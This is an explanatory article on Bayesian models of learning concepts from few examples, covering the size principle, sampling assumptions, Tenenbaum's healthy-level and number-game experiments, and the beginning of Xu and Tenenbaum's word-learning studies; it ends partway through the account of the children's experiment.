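# Bayesian concept learning from few examples, and its use for inferring rules and goals

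## How a few examples can point to one rule

Bayesian concept learning is a family of mathematical models, from cognitive science and statistics, of how a learner infers a general rule from a handful of examples. A concept is any way of sorting things into members and non-members, such as "rabbit", "even number" or "sentence of English". The set of all its members is its extension. A positive example is a thing that somebody shows or labels as a member. People can learn a concept from very few of these. A child who sees two or three rabbits and hears the word each time will usually apply it to the right animals afterwards, and adults pick up number patterns, house rules and other people's intentions from about as few examples. The models are meant to explain why people so often guess the intended concept. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, in *A Bayesian Framework for Concept Learning*,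 also hoped for machines that could learn from a user's examples "the way other humans can".

### Why the examples cannot settle it alone

Any finite set of examples fits an enormous number of rules. If a teacher picks three objects from a box of 100 as members of a concept, each of the other 97 may or may not belong to it. The concept could therefore cover any of 2⁹⁷ different sets of objects, about 1.6 × 10²⁹.

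Philosophers have described cases where even unlimited examples don't seem to help. In W. V. Quine's example, from 1960, a linguist in a foreign country hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing at more rabbits can't rule out any of these meanings, because wherever one applies, so do the others. In Nelson Goodman's example, from the 1950s, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but predicting that all emeralds are green and predicting that all are grue lead to different expectations about emeralds dug up after that date. Tenenbaum wrote that few children are puzzled by how far to generalize, though many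 philosophers have been.

A learner who sees only examples that belong to a concept will eventually meet one that a too-narrow guess excludes, but will also never meet a counterexample to a guess that is too broad. For example, English speakers shorten "is" in "He's taller than she is", but nobody says "He is taller than she's". A child might well conclude that "is" can always be shortened, and *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) explains that every contraction the child hears fits this over-general rule. Other people could correct the child's mistakes, but children seem to learn without much correction.

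In 1967 E. Mark Gold expressed this worry mathematically. His learner receives an endless list of sentences from an unknown language, in any order, with every sentence of the language appearing at least once. After each sentence it guesses the language, and it succeeds if its guesses eventually become correct and stop changing. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every list for every language in a collection that contains an endless chain of ever larger languages and also the language made up of all their sentences. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, note that this rules out learning in Gold's sense for most formal language families of interest.

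A preference for narrow rules does not get a learner around Gold's theorem. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, shows that the proof applies to every possible learner, including those with built-in preferences and those that notice which sentences they haven't heard. The assumption about the data has to change instead. Gold lets an adversary order the examples to mislead the learner, whereas a probabilistic learner assumes that they arrive at random from the true language, with some sentences more common than others. Under that assumption, never hearing "than she's" is evidence against the broad rule, because if the rule were true, the phrase should have come up by now.

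### Prior, likelihood, posterior

A Bayesian learner starts with a hypothesis space, written H: the set of candidate rules that it can consider at all. For present purposes each candidate h is just the set of things it would admit. The prior, P(h), is how probable the learner takes h to be before seeing any examples. The likelihood, P(X | h), is how probable the examples X = x₁, …, xₙ would be if h were the true rule. Bayes' rule turns these into the posterior, the probability of h once the examples are in:

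P(h | X) = P(X | h) P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) P(h′)

The denominator sums over every h′ in H, which makes the posteriors add up to one. It is the same for every rule, so we can compare two rules by likelihood times prior alone.

The learner does not then have to pick a winner. Asked whether some new thing y belongs to the concept C, it lets every hypothesis vote, with a weight equal to its posterior:

P(y ∈ C | X) = Σ P(h | X), summed over those h that contain y

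In hypothesis averaging, the learner estimates the probability that a new item belongs to the concept by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the rules that include it. These estimates fall gradually from near-certain members to unlikely ones when the posterior is spread over many rules, but they are all close to 1 or 0 when one rule has nearly all of the posterior probability.

### The size principle

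So far nothing favours a narrow rule over a broad one. The preference comes out of the likelihood, by an argument that Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, set out in the late 1990s. Suppose that examples are random draws from the concept, each member as likely as any other. If h is the true rule and has |h| members, each particular member has probability 1/|h| of coming up on a given draw. The draws are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

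P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ if h contains all n examples, and 0 otherwise

Each rule divides a total probability of one equally among its members, so each member of a larger rule gets less. If two rules both contain all n examples, the smaller rule gains over the larger by a factor equal to the ratio of the larger size to the smaller, raised to the power n. This advantage, known as the size principle, grows exponentially with the number of examples.

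A friend has either a six-sided die, numbered 1 to 6, or a ten-sided die, numbered 1 to 10, and the learner thinks the two equally likely. The friend rolls the die four times out of sight and reports 3, 5, 2 and 6. The six-sided die produces that sequence with probability (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296, and the ten-sided die with probability (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The sequence is therefore (10/6)⁴, or about 7.7, times as likely with the six-sided die. Since the priors are equal, the posterior probability of the six-sided die is 7.7/8.7, or about 0.89. A ten-sided die could also have produced these rolls, but it would be a bit of a coincidence for all four to be six or below.

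Hypothesis averaging then gives the probability that the die has a particular face. It certainly has a face marked 5, because both candidates do. The probability that it has a face marked 8 is 0.11, because only the ten-sided die has one. After a single roll of six or less, the probability that the die is six-sided would have been 0.63, and after ten such rolls it would be above 0.99. One roll of 8 would rule out the six-sided die.

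A prior against the narrower rule can delay this conclusion. If ten-sided dice were eight times as common in the friend's collection, the probability of the six-sided die would be just under 0.5 after four low rolls and about 0.62 after a fifth. Hsu and colleagues describe the same balance in terms of code length. An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an event of probability p, so each roll takes about 2.6 bits under the six-sided hypothesis and 3.3 under the ten-sided one. A prior eight times lower adds three bits to the six-sided hypothesis, but that hypothesis saves about 0.74 bits a roll, so its total code is shorter by the fifth roll. Hsu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to grammar. The restricted rule for contracting "is" takes longer to state but encodes what the child hears more briefly, so with enough speech it gives the shorter total code.

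The size principle, however, is not enough on its own. Suppose the learner with the box of 100 objects treats every possible subset as a candidate, all equally probable beforehand. After three examples, the size principle favors smaller subsets, but the learner still gives each of the remaining 97 objects the same probability of membership, whether or not it resembles the examples. That probability is a little under one half, down only slightly from one half before the examples. To generalize, the learner needs a hypothesis space that leaves out most subsets, or a prior that puts very little weight on them.

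The models also deal with Quine's and Goodman's puzzles by excluding odd hypotheses or giving them low priors, which some readers will feel is too easy. Poth (2023), in *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity*, observes that Bayesian models of word learning exclude "undetached slices" of an animal from the hypothesis space before learning begins, and that the analysis lacks a mechanism for deciding which candidates to include. That seems right, since Bayes' rule shows how to choose among "green", "emerald-coloured" and "grue" given some prior weights, but not why "grue" should get a low one.

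### Strong and weak sampling

The derivation assumed that the examples were drawn from the concept, which is called strong sampling. The alternative is weak sampling, in which items are picked without regard to the concept and only afterwards labelled as members or non-members.

In a variation of the dice story, the friend doesn't roll the die. Instead, the learner asks whether it has a 3, a 5, a 2 and a 6, and the friend looks at the die and says yes each time. The learner has the same four positive examples as before, but the answers would all be yes for either a six-sided or a ten-sided die. Both likelihoods are therefore 1, and the posterior stays at one half. Under weak sampling, every hypothesis that fits the labels has the same likelihood whatever its size, so the size principle doesn't apply. More yeses to numbers below seven wouldn't change the posterior, but asking about 8 would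 show which die the friend has.

Neither assumption is correct in general. As Tenenbaum says, weak sampling is the natural model when the learner or a random process chooses the objects for a teacher to label, but a poor one when somebody deliberately offers examples of a concept. Neither assumption fits well when a teacher selects examples to lead the learner to the right hypothesis, which is called pedagogical sampling. Whether people notice these differences is an empirical question. A learner who sees the same objects with the same labels can be right to draw different conclusions, depending on how the objects were chosen. A learner who is mistaken about how they were chosen can therefore become confident in the wrong rule.

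How much of Gold's problem goes away depends on the same assumption. Random examples alone are not enough, because the learner also has to know something about how often sentences should turn up. In *Learning of Indexed Language Families from Stochastic Input*, Kapur and Bilardi proved that if the learner must cope with any probability distribution over the sentences, the families it can learn with probability above one half are exactly those it could already learn from all of Gold's lists. Charikar and colleagues likewise report that for a collection outside Gold's learnable class, no learner's chance of error shrinks to zero as random examples accumulate. In an earlier paper, *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (1992), Kapur and Bilardi gave the learner a way to compute a lower bound on the probability of each sentence under each candidate language. The learner can then acquire, with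 probability one, any family of languages whose members a computer can list and check.

A lower bound on how often a kind of sentence occurs lets the learner treat its absence as evidence. Suppose that under the broad grammar a sentence ending in "than she's" must occur at least once in 10,000 sentences on average. The chance of hearing none in 100,000 independent sentences is then at most about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000, so hearing none is strong evidence against the broad grammar. Without the bound, the learner could always suppose that such sentences are legal but very rare. The uniform draw behind the size principle is a stronger assumption than a lower bound, since it fixes every member's probability exactly.

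In *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2010) instead assume only that sentences are drawn independently from some distribution that a computer could calculate. They describe an algorithm that almost surely settles on that distribution, and therefore on the language. They acknowledge that real sentences are not independent, and they leave open how many sentences the algorithm would need.

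That last gap is large for a learner with three examples. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) argue that positive results of this sort make a wide range of concepts learnable by narrowing the range of data on which the learner must succeed. Every algorithm they know of that learns all computable languages needs infeasible amounts of time and data. They conclude that learning from feasible amounts requires a restricted hypothesis space. They are defending innate linguistic knowledge, but one can accept their point about data, which the box of 100 objects already illustrates, without accepting that view.

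Hsu and colleagues estimated how long this evidence takes to build up in practice. They studied 17 English constructions that have a general rule with exceptions, such as "going to", which shrinks to "gonna" before a verb ("I'm gonna leave") but not before a place. For each, they compared the number of bits needed to state the restriction with the number it saves per occurrence, and used a corpus of 385 million words to estimate how often the construction comes up. They estimated that some restrictions could be learned within a few years, while others would take more than a human lifetime. The absolute figures depend heavily on an assumption about the size of the child's grammar, so only the ranking deserves much trust. A learner of this kind also over-generalizes at first and later learns the exceptions, as children do.

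### Bruner, Shepard, and the 2001 synthesis

Psychologists had worked on parts of this account long before anyone put them together. Tenenbaum traces one part, the strategy of generalizing no further than the smallest rule that includes all the positive examples, to *A Study of Thinking* (1956), by Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin. In Bayesian terms, a learner using this strategy always picks the hypothesis with the highest likelihood and ignores the rest. It reaches the true concept when it has many examples, but it is extremely conservative when it has few. In the dice story, it would conclude after a single roll of 3 that the die has six sides, and rule out a face marked 8.

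In 1987, Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalization. Under this law, the probability that a person or animal will extend what it has learned about one stimulus to another falls exponentially with the psychological, rather than physical, distance between them. Experimenters reconstruct this distance by placing stimuli on a map so that those that subjects treat alike lie close together. Researchers have since found the exponential curve in many species, including honeybees, though it doesn't hold when an animal can barely tell the stimuli apart.

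Shepard also proposed an explanation for the curve, which Shepard and Kannappan summarize in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. For example, a bird eats one worm and finds it good. Worms of that kind occupy some region of the bird's psychological space, but the bird does not know the region's location or size. To judge a second worm, it must estimate how likely a region that covers the first worm is to cover the second as well, averaging over all the possible regions.

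In one dimension, such as a scale of colour, the chance that a region covers the first worm is proportional to the region's length, s. If it covers that worm, the chance that it also covers a worm at distance d is 1 − d/s, or zero if s is less than d. If the bird's prior over lengths is exponential with mean μ, averaging this chance over the lengths of regions that cover the first worm gives exactly e^(−d/μ). This prior is the maximum-entropy choice, meaning that it assumes the least beyond the mean. Other reasonable priors give curves of nearly the same shape, which is why Shepard could expect the law to hold so widely.

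Shepard's bird has met only one worm, and his analysis assumes weak sampling, meaning that the worm merely happens to lie inside the region. In 2001 Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, then both at Stanford, kept Shepard's regions and his averaging but made two changes. First, they let the learner see several examples and treat them as draws from the region, which brings in the size principle. Second, they let the regions be any subsets, so that the same equations cover multiples of ten or kinds of animal as well as stretches of a scale.

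Suppose the tightest interval around n examples on a line has length r, and a rival interval extends d further. With the first change, the rival's likelihood relative to the tightest interval is (r/(r + d))ⁿ. If three examples span 10 units, a rival twice as long has an eighth of the tightest interval's likelihood. With ten examples over the same span, it has about a thousandth. When the examples lie closer together, r is smaller, and the relative likelihood of a rival extending d further falls faster. So after one or two examples, a Bayesian learner generalizes rather like Shepard's bird, with a broad and gradual falloff, and it approaches Bruner's smallest rule as the number of examples grows. This shift happens because the posterior becomes more concentrated, without a switch between two systems.

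Tenenbaum and Griffiths also found a connection to theories of similarity. In Amos Tversky's 1977 model, two things are more alike when they share more features and have fewer that belong to only one of them. If each hypothesis is treated as a feature shared by its members, the formula for generalizing from x to y has the same form as one version of Tversky's. Hypotheses that contain both x and y strengthen the generalization, those that contain only x weaken it, and those that contain only y have no effect. Generalizing from x to y can therefore be easier than generalizing from y to x. Tversky had documented this kind of asymmetry in similarity judgments and allowed for it in his model, but he had not explained why it arises.

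### What is computed, and how

These models describe what a good solution to the problem would compute, and don't imply that brains actually sum over hypotheses. The vision scientist David Marr separated this level of explanation from the questions of which steps a system takes and what it is made of. Cheng (2001), in *Generalization and Tinbergen's four whys*, makes a similar point about Shepard's law. The law gives a functional explanation, which describes how an animal benefits from generalizing in this way and leaves the mechanism to other theories.

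Shepard and Kannappan built one such mechanism. Their network has a row of 20 input units, one for each stimulus on a scale such as pitch, and above them layers of hidden units that respond to wider and wider stretches of the row. Connections weaken exponentially with height. When a response to one stimulus is rewarded, a simple rule strengthens the connections from the units that were active. A neighbouring stimulus activates some of the same units, so it produces part of the response. The response falls off exponentially with distance, as the theory requires. The wide units correspond to large regions and the narrow ones to small regions, but the network never applies Bayes' rule.

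Poth uses the size principle to show a limitation of staying at Marr's upper level. The formula needs |h|, the number of things that fall under a concept. This is easy to count for a die, but nobody knows how many rabbits there are or will be. A learner who favours "rabbit" over "animal" because it is the smaller concept must therefore be using some stand-in for size, and the equations don't specify what that is.

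## Guessing healthy levels and hidden number rules

In the late 1990s Tenenbaum tested the size principle in two settings where a concept's size is easy to measure. In one, a concept is a rectangle on a screen and its size is its area. In the other, a concept is a set of whole numbers up to 100 and its size is how many numbers it contains. Very few people took part, but each made a couple of hundred judgments. The rival models also make such different predictions that even small groups give useful evidence.

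### Rectangles of healthy levels

Six people from the MIT community saw dots on a screen that represented a graph of blood levels. Each dot was a healthy person, with the level of one substance, such as insulin, on the horizontal axis and the level of another, such as cholesterol, on the vertical axis. In the cover story, doctors had set a minimum and a maximum healthy level for each substance, so the healthy region was a rectangle. Participants were told that the dots were picked at random from this rectangle, and they had to draw it with the mouse as accurately as they could.

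Each trial had a new rectangle to guess and showed 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 or 50 dots. The dots spanned between a quarter of a unit and 8 units in each direction, in a window 24 units wide. The number of dots, their horizontal range and their vertical range each took six values, and everyone completed all 216 combinations. No trial showed an unhealthy person. Tenenbaum then measured how far each drawn rectangle extended beyond the outermost dots.

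The Bayesian prediction is easiest to derive for a single substance. Suppose n healthy levels span a range r. The candidate concepts are intervals, and an interval of length s must be at least as long as r to cover the examples. It can slide through a distance s − r and still cover all of them. By the size principle, its likelihood is 1/sⁿ. For the prior, suppose the learner has no idea of the scale. The usual choice is then a prior proportional to 1/s, which gives intervals between 1 and 2 units long the same total probability as intervals between 10 and 20 units long. Multiplying these three terms and adding up over all lengths gives the total weight of the intervals that cover the examples:

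∫ (s − r)/sⁿ⁺¹ ds, from s = r to infinity, = 1/(n(n − 1)rⁿ⁻¹)

Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, works through the integration line by line. Now take a new level y, at a distance d beyond the nearest example. An interval that covers y as well as the examples must cover a range of r + d, so the total weight of such intervals is the same expression with r + d in place of r. The probability that y is healthy is the second total divided by the first:

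P(y ∈ C | X) = (r/(r + d))ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/(1 + d/r)ⁿ⁻¹

The exponent is n − 1, rather than the n that applies when a learner compares just two intervals, because longer intervals can sit in more positions, which partly offsets the penalty for their size. For two substances, the learner multiplies the two probabilities. With a single example, r is zero and the formula breaks down, which seems reasonable because a learner with no expectations about scale can't infer it from one dot.

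If people include every point that is more likely than not to be healthy, their boundary should fall where the probability of being healthy is one half, at d = r(2^(1/(n − 1)) − 1).

| Number of examples | Distance of the 50% boundary beyond the examples |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 r |
| 3 | 0.41 r |
| 4 | 0.26 r |
| 6 | 0.15 r |
| 10 | 0.08 r |
| 50 | 0.01 r |

For example, a learner given two healthy levels, 100 and 110, should guess a healthy range of 90 to 120. A third level between them narrows the guess to about 96 to 114, and six levels spanning the same 100 to 110 narrow it to about 98.5 to 111.5.

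People's rectangles followed this pattern. They extended further beyond the dots when the dots were more spread out, and less far when there were more dots. The spread also mattered much less when there were many dots.

Neither of the alternative models can produce these trends. A learner who picks the smallest fitting rectangle stops at the outermost dots on every trial, whereas people went beyond them, especially when there were few dots. The other model averages over hypotheses without the size principle, as a learner who assumes weak sampling would. With an exponential prior on side lengths with mean σ, this learner's boundary always lies 0.69σ beyond the dots, regardless of their number or spread. Some value of σ can match people's responses in any one condition, but the same value will be wrong in most of the others.

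For two dots 8 units apart, the scale-free prior puts the boundary too far out, at 8 units on either side, so the rectangle would fill the whole 24-unit window. People extended the rectangle less, presumably because the window gave them some idea of how big a rectangle could be. When Tenenbaum instead used the exponential prior, with an average side of 5 units, the model put the boundary only about 2 units out and fitted people's averages closely. He chose the 5-unit average knowing the data, so the close fit is less impressive than it looks. But both priors produce the three trends, so the trends don't depend on this choice.

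In his thesis, Tenenbaum considers two other explanations. One is that participants might have learned the pattern during the 24 practice trials, after each of which they saw the "true" rectangle. But the true rectangles varied so much that the practice trials show no clear trend, while five of the six participants each show the trends in the main experiment. The other explanation is that people relied on a visual sense of how a box around some dots should look. To test this, Tenenbaum gave six new people the healthy levels as numbers between 1000 and 2000 and had them set a minimum and a maximum with sliders over 108 trials. The same three trends appeared, at similar distances after he adjusted for the difference in scale.

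A more important limitation is that both groups knew the examples were random draws from the healthy range. The experiments therefore show that people can use the size principle when strong sampling holds and they know it, but not that people assume strong sampling unprompted. Averages over six people can also hide differences between them. Navarro, Dry and Lee later ran one-dimensional tasks and fitted each person's data separately (*Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*). Most people behaved as if they assumed a mixture of strong and weak sampling, and the mixture varied a lot from person to person.

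### What a learner gains and risks by assuming so much

Most of the change in people's guesses happened between 2 and 10 examples. Tenenbaum notes that under standard learning theory, without assumptions like those of the Bayesian model, a learner needs well over 100 examples for 95% confidence that its error on this task is below 5%. The Bayesian learner needs fewer because it assumes that the concept is a rectangle and that the examples are drawn from it at random. If either assumption is false, its guarantees no longer hold. Tenenbaum counts this in the model's favour, since people also jump to conclusions and are sometimes badly wrong. That is a good argument for the model as a description of people, but a drawback for anyone using the method to find out what somebody meant.

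Background knowledge can make even one example informative. Suppose doctors have set a range of acceptable blood levels for lead, and a level drawn at random from that range is 107. No amount of lead is necessary for health, so the range must start at zero and only its maximum, M, is unknown. With a scale-free prior of 1/M and a likelihood of 1/M, the probability that the maximum exceeds m is 107/m, which is one half at m = 214. Tenenbaum's guess is "around 200". He then adds seven more levels, all below 107. The probability becomes (107/m)⁸, which is one half at about m = 117, close to the 110 or 115 that he finds plausible. The body needs insulin, so nobody expects its range to start at zero, and a single level of 107 leaves both the minimum and the maximum uncertain.

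The basic model also cannot tolerate a wrongly labelled example. The true rule does not contain that example, so the rule gets a likelihood of zero, which no later evidence can raise. Murphy describes a remedy from Tenenbaum's thesis, in which the learner considers that some examples may be errors. Suppose levels lie on a scale 1,000 units long, and one reading in 100 is an error that could fall anywhere on it. Four readings lie between 100 and 110, and a fifth is 310. If all five are genuine, they span 210 units, and the formula above gives them a weight of 1/(5 × 4 × 210⁴). If the fifth is an error, the other four have a weight of 1/(4 × 3 × 10³), which the learner multiplies by 1/100 for the chance of an error and by 1/1,000 for its position. The second product is about 32 times the first, so the learner should largely ignore the reading of 310. This is mainly due to the size principle,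 because an interval that included 310 would have to be much longer.

### The number game

Rectangles are a simple kind of concept and all belong to one family, but a learner often has to consider several families at once. Murphy gives the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400 as an example. If these are healthy cholesterol levels, 1183 seems more likely to be healthy than 400, but if they come from an arithmetic rule, 400 seems the better guess.

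Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, asked eight people to imagine short computer programs that return yes or no for any whole number up to 100. A program might accept odd numbers, for instance, or numbers between 30 and 45. Participants saw one or four random examples of numbers that a program accepted, then rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 test numbers. They used a seven-point scale, and Tenenbaum converted their ratings to probabilities. The single-example trials came first so that the four-example trials could not influence them.

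Given only 16, people rated most test numbers about equally likely, but rated numbers that resembled 16 in some way slightly higher. They rated 8 above 9 or 6, which suggests some attention to arithmetic, and 17 above 87, which suggests some attention to closeness.

Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, participants gave powers of two ratings near 1 and all other test numbers ratings near 0. But the examples don't logically require that rule, since they are also all even and all below 80.

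Given 16, 23, 19 and 20, people judged other numbers only by how close they were to the examples. Their ratings fell gradually on both sides and dropped below one half about 2 or 3 beyond the smallest and largest examples, roughly the typical gap between neighbouring examples. Sets containing 60 gave the same contrast. People took 60, 80, 10 and 30 to mean multiples of ten, and 60, 52, 57 and 55 to mean numbers close to those.

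To model these judgments, Tenenbaum needed a hypothesis space that left out nearly all possible sets of numbers, for the same reason as with the box of 100 objects. Earlier studies had asked people how similar they found the digits 0 to 9. Statistical analysis of the answers had revealed groups with a shared arithmetical property, such as {2, 4, 8} and {3, 6, 9}, and runs of consecutive numbers, such as {1, 2, 3, 4}. Repeating the analysis for a hundred numbers was impractical, so Tenenbaum wrote a similar list of 5,083 hypotheses by hand. It contains all 5,050 intervals of consecutive numbers and 33 mathematical rules, which cover odd, even, square, cube and prime numbers, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers with the same last digit.

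He gave half of the prior probability to the mathematical rules and divided it equally among them, so each has a prior of about 0.015. He divided the other half among the intervals, giving more to those about ten numbers long than to very short or very long ones. There are so many intervals that the average one has a prior about 150 times lower than a mathematical rule's. In effect, the learner first considers whether the program tests for arithmetic or for size, then which program of that kind it is.

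### Why "powers of two" beats "even numbers"

There are 6 powers of two and 50 even numbers from 2 to 100. A random example is 16 with probability 1/6 if the program accepts powers of two, and 1/50 if it accepts even numbers. A single example of 16 therefore favours "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8.3 to 1. After the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. The two rules have the same prior in Tenenbaum's model, so this is also the ratio of their posteriors. Even a learner who started out thinking "even numbers" a hundred times more probable would favour "powers of two" by about 48 to 1 after these four examples.

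The size principle alone cannot explain why a learner chooses "powers of two", because an even smaller rule fits the examples. The rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" contains only the four numbers the learner has seen, so its likelihood is higher by a factor of (6/4)⁴, or about 5. Any set of examples fits a rule that contains only those examples, so a learner guided by likelihood alone would never generalize. To prefer "powers of two", the learner must start out thinking that the rule with exceptions is less than a fifth as probable.

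Tenenbaum's model leaves this rule out of the hypothesis space. Murphy points out that there is no sharp difference between leaving a rule out and giving it a prior of zero, but a prior of zero has a different effect from a low one. Suppose the program accepts only 2, 8, 16 and 64. A learner with a low prior for that rule would eventually accept it, because each further example that is neither 4 nor 32 multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5. Tenenbaum's learner would keep believing in "powers of two" however many examples it saw.

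People may be slightly more open-minded than that. Tenenbaum reports in the thesis that they almost always gave the top rating of 7 to numbers they had seen as examples, but very rarely to any other number, even one that fitted the obvious rule. He suggests they may have been allowing for odd rules, or for an experimenter trying to trick them. They may also just have used 7 to mean "certain" and 6 to mean "almost certain".

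### Gradual and all-or-none generalization

Tenenbaum compared the models using R², the share of the variation in people's ratings that a model's predictions account for. R² was 0.91 for the full model, 0.74 without the size principle, and 0.47 without hypothesis averaging.

The model without the size principle did well when people had seen only one example, but its predictions did not sharpen after four. Murphy shows why with a learner who has three hypotheses: powers of two, even numbers, and all numbers up to 100. All three fit 16, 8, 2 and 64, so each keeps a weight of one third, and seeing more powers of two would not change this. The learner therefore gives 88, which fits two of the hypotheses, a probability of 2/3, and 87, which fits one, a probability of 1/3.

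The model without averaging, which always picks the smallest rule that fits, did well on the powers of two but was too cautious elsewhere. Extra examples can also make it accept more numbers. The smallest mathematical rule that contains 16 is "powers of four", but after 8, 2 and 64 are added, the smallest that fits is "powers of two". One would expect extra examples to narrow a vague initial guess, as they do in the full model.

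The full model can behave in either way, depending on how widely the posterior is spread. Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an online version of the model with a slightly different prior, shows the posterior after the single example 16. "Powers of four" has 0.33, "powers of two" 0.16, and squares and numbers ending in 6 have 0.10 each. Multiples of eight have 0.08, multiples of four 0.04 and even numbers 0.02. More than a thousand intervals around 16 share the rest. Four of these mathematical rules include 32. Their posteriors add up to 0.30, and intervals wide enough to include 32 raise its probability to 0.34. 17 fits none of the rules and gets its 0.15 from intervals alone, while 87 gets almost nothing. The predictions are therefore graded and higher for numbers that share more properties with 16, so they resemble similarity judgments even though the model only adds up the probabilities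 of the rules that include each number.

After four powers of two, one rule has nearly all of the posterior, and the predictions are close to 0 or 1. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, no mathematical rule on the list fits, and the intervals that fit best are nearly the same size. The tightest, from 16 to 23, has 8 members, and extending it by one number at either end gives 9. Its lead over these longer intervals is only (9/8)⁴, or 1.6 to 1, compared with 4,800 to 1 for the powers of two. It would take 72 examples to match that lead, and until then many overlapping intervals keep a share of the posterior. Fewer of these intervals include numbers further from the examples, so the probability of membership falls gradually.

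The number of examples people need depends on whether the smallest rule that fits is much smaller than the next smallest. When it is, three or four examples are usually enough for a confident judgment. Tenenbaum connects this with folk rules about the number three, such as the Talmudic presumption that people will continue a practice they have carried out in the same way three times. When guessing healthy levels, by contrast, the possible rectangles overlap so densely that people needed about 50 dots before they settled on the smallest one that fits.

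### How much the number game shows

An R² of 0.91 is high, but it comes from eight people, all from the MIT community, and from example sets that Tenenbaum designed to bring out either a rule or a sense of closeness. He also wrote the hypothesis space himself and admits in the thesis that the particular choices were arbitrary. The thesis version has 5,090 hypotheses and gives two thirds of the prior to mathematical rules instead of half. He chose those settings by intuition before he ran the experiment, so he is less likely to have tuned them to the answers. Any reasonable change to the list would alter the exact probabilities but should preserve the general contrast between rules and closeness. A learner whose list lacked "powers of two" could not have reached that answer, however many examples it saw.

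The model also missed some details. After 60, 52, 57 and 55, people's ratings changed abruptly at 50 and 60 instead of falling off smoothly, and after 81, 98, 86 and 93 they changed abruptly at 70. People seem to favour intervals that begin or end at a multiple of ten, and several participants described their answers that way. Tenenbaum proposes giving such intervals a higher prior. That would probably improve the fit, but if a modeller can adjust the prior after every mismatch, a good fit is weaker evidence for the theory, which then has to be tested on new examples. The model also predicts that the order of the examples makes no difference, because likelihoods can be multiplied in any order, but people's answers sometimes depend on it.

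When Tenenbaum asked participants how they had reached their answers, they didn't mention any of this arithmetic. With one example, they said they looked for numbers that shared properties with it. With four, they said they used a rule if one "popped out" and otherwise judged numbers by how close they were to the examples. These shortcuts resemble the two incomplete models, and people seem to have used each one where its results are close to those of the full calculation. They may have learned when a few examples are enough to trust a rule, without ever weighing thousands of hypotheses.

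Tenenbaum's data came from eight people and covered eight example sets. Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016) published a much larger collection of judgments from the same kind of game, covering 255 sets. They showed people a set such as {16, 12} and asked which other numbers, such as 1, 5, 2 or 98, were likely to belong to it. Because 16 and 12 fit "multiples of four" and "even numbers" but also a short interval, the pair suggests one kind of answer less clearly than most of Tenenbaum's four-number sets do. The answers across the dataset again included both rules, such as even numbers and powers of two, and judgments of closeness, such as "numbers near 50". Researchers have also used the game to compare people with language models. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) found that the models relied more on mathematical rules than people did and needed more examples before they generalized.

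## Learning a new word from one or three pictures

Poth pointed out that a learner who applies the size principle to words needs a proxy for size. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) proposed one and used it to predict how people would extend a new word after seeing one or three examples.

Suppose a child sees a dalmatian and hears someone call it a "fep". The word could mean "dalmatian", "dog", "mammal" or "animal". Every dalmatian belongs to all four categories, so seeing more dalmatians can't rule any of them out. But if the next two feps are also dalmatians, "dalmatian" looks like a better guess than "dog", because three dogs picked at random would rarely all be dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum call such an unlikely match a suspicious coincidence. The suspicious coincidence effect is people's tendency to extend a word less widely after several similar examples than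 after one.

### Elimination and association

Xu and Tenenbaum argued against two older accounts of word learning. In one, the learner starts with a list of possible meanings and crosses off those that the examples contradict. Supporters of this account shorten the list by assuming that children expect a noun to name whole objects rather than parts, and natural kinds rather than mixtures such as "dogs and the Lone Ranger's horse". The psychologist Ellen Markman suggested that learners also expect a noun to name a basic-level category, which is an everyday category such as "dog". This expectation would let a child learn "dog" from a single dalmatian, but it would make "dalmatian" and "animal" harder to learn.

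Elimination can't explain the suspicious coincidence effect. The second and third dalmatians rule out no categories that the first hadn't already ruled out, so the learner's guess should stay the same. Bruner's strategy of choosing the smallest category that fits doesn't explain it either, because a learner using it would already guess "dalmatian" after one example.

In the other account, the learner associates a word with the features present when somebody says it. A dalmatian has spots as well as the features of dogs in general. Both have accompanied the word every time, whether the learner has seen one fep or three, so association gives no reason to prefer "dalmatian" to "dog" as the word's meaning. Xu and Tenenbaum accept that one could repair such a model, for instance by changing how fast it learns from more specific features, but this would build in a version of the size principle.

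### Three experiments with adults and children

In the first experiment, 22 students at MIT and Stanford helped a puppet called Mr. Frog, who spoke a different language. On each of 12 trials, they saw one or three pictures labeled with a new word, then looked through 24 more pictures and clicked on the other things the word named. The examples could be one dalmatian, three dalmatians, three different dogs, or three different animals (a dalmatian, a toucan and a pig). The 24 pictures always included two more dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals, and the rest showed vegetables and vehicles. Other trials followed the same structure with green peppers or yellow trucks in place of dalmatians.

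Xu and Tenenbaum then ran the task with 36 three- and four-year-olds, using toys instead of photographs. Each child saw either one or three examples of each word. The children picked few toys of any kind, perhaps because choosing freely among 24 was too demanding. They chose other dogs 31% of the time after one dalmatian and 13% after three.

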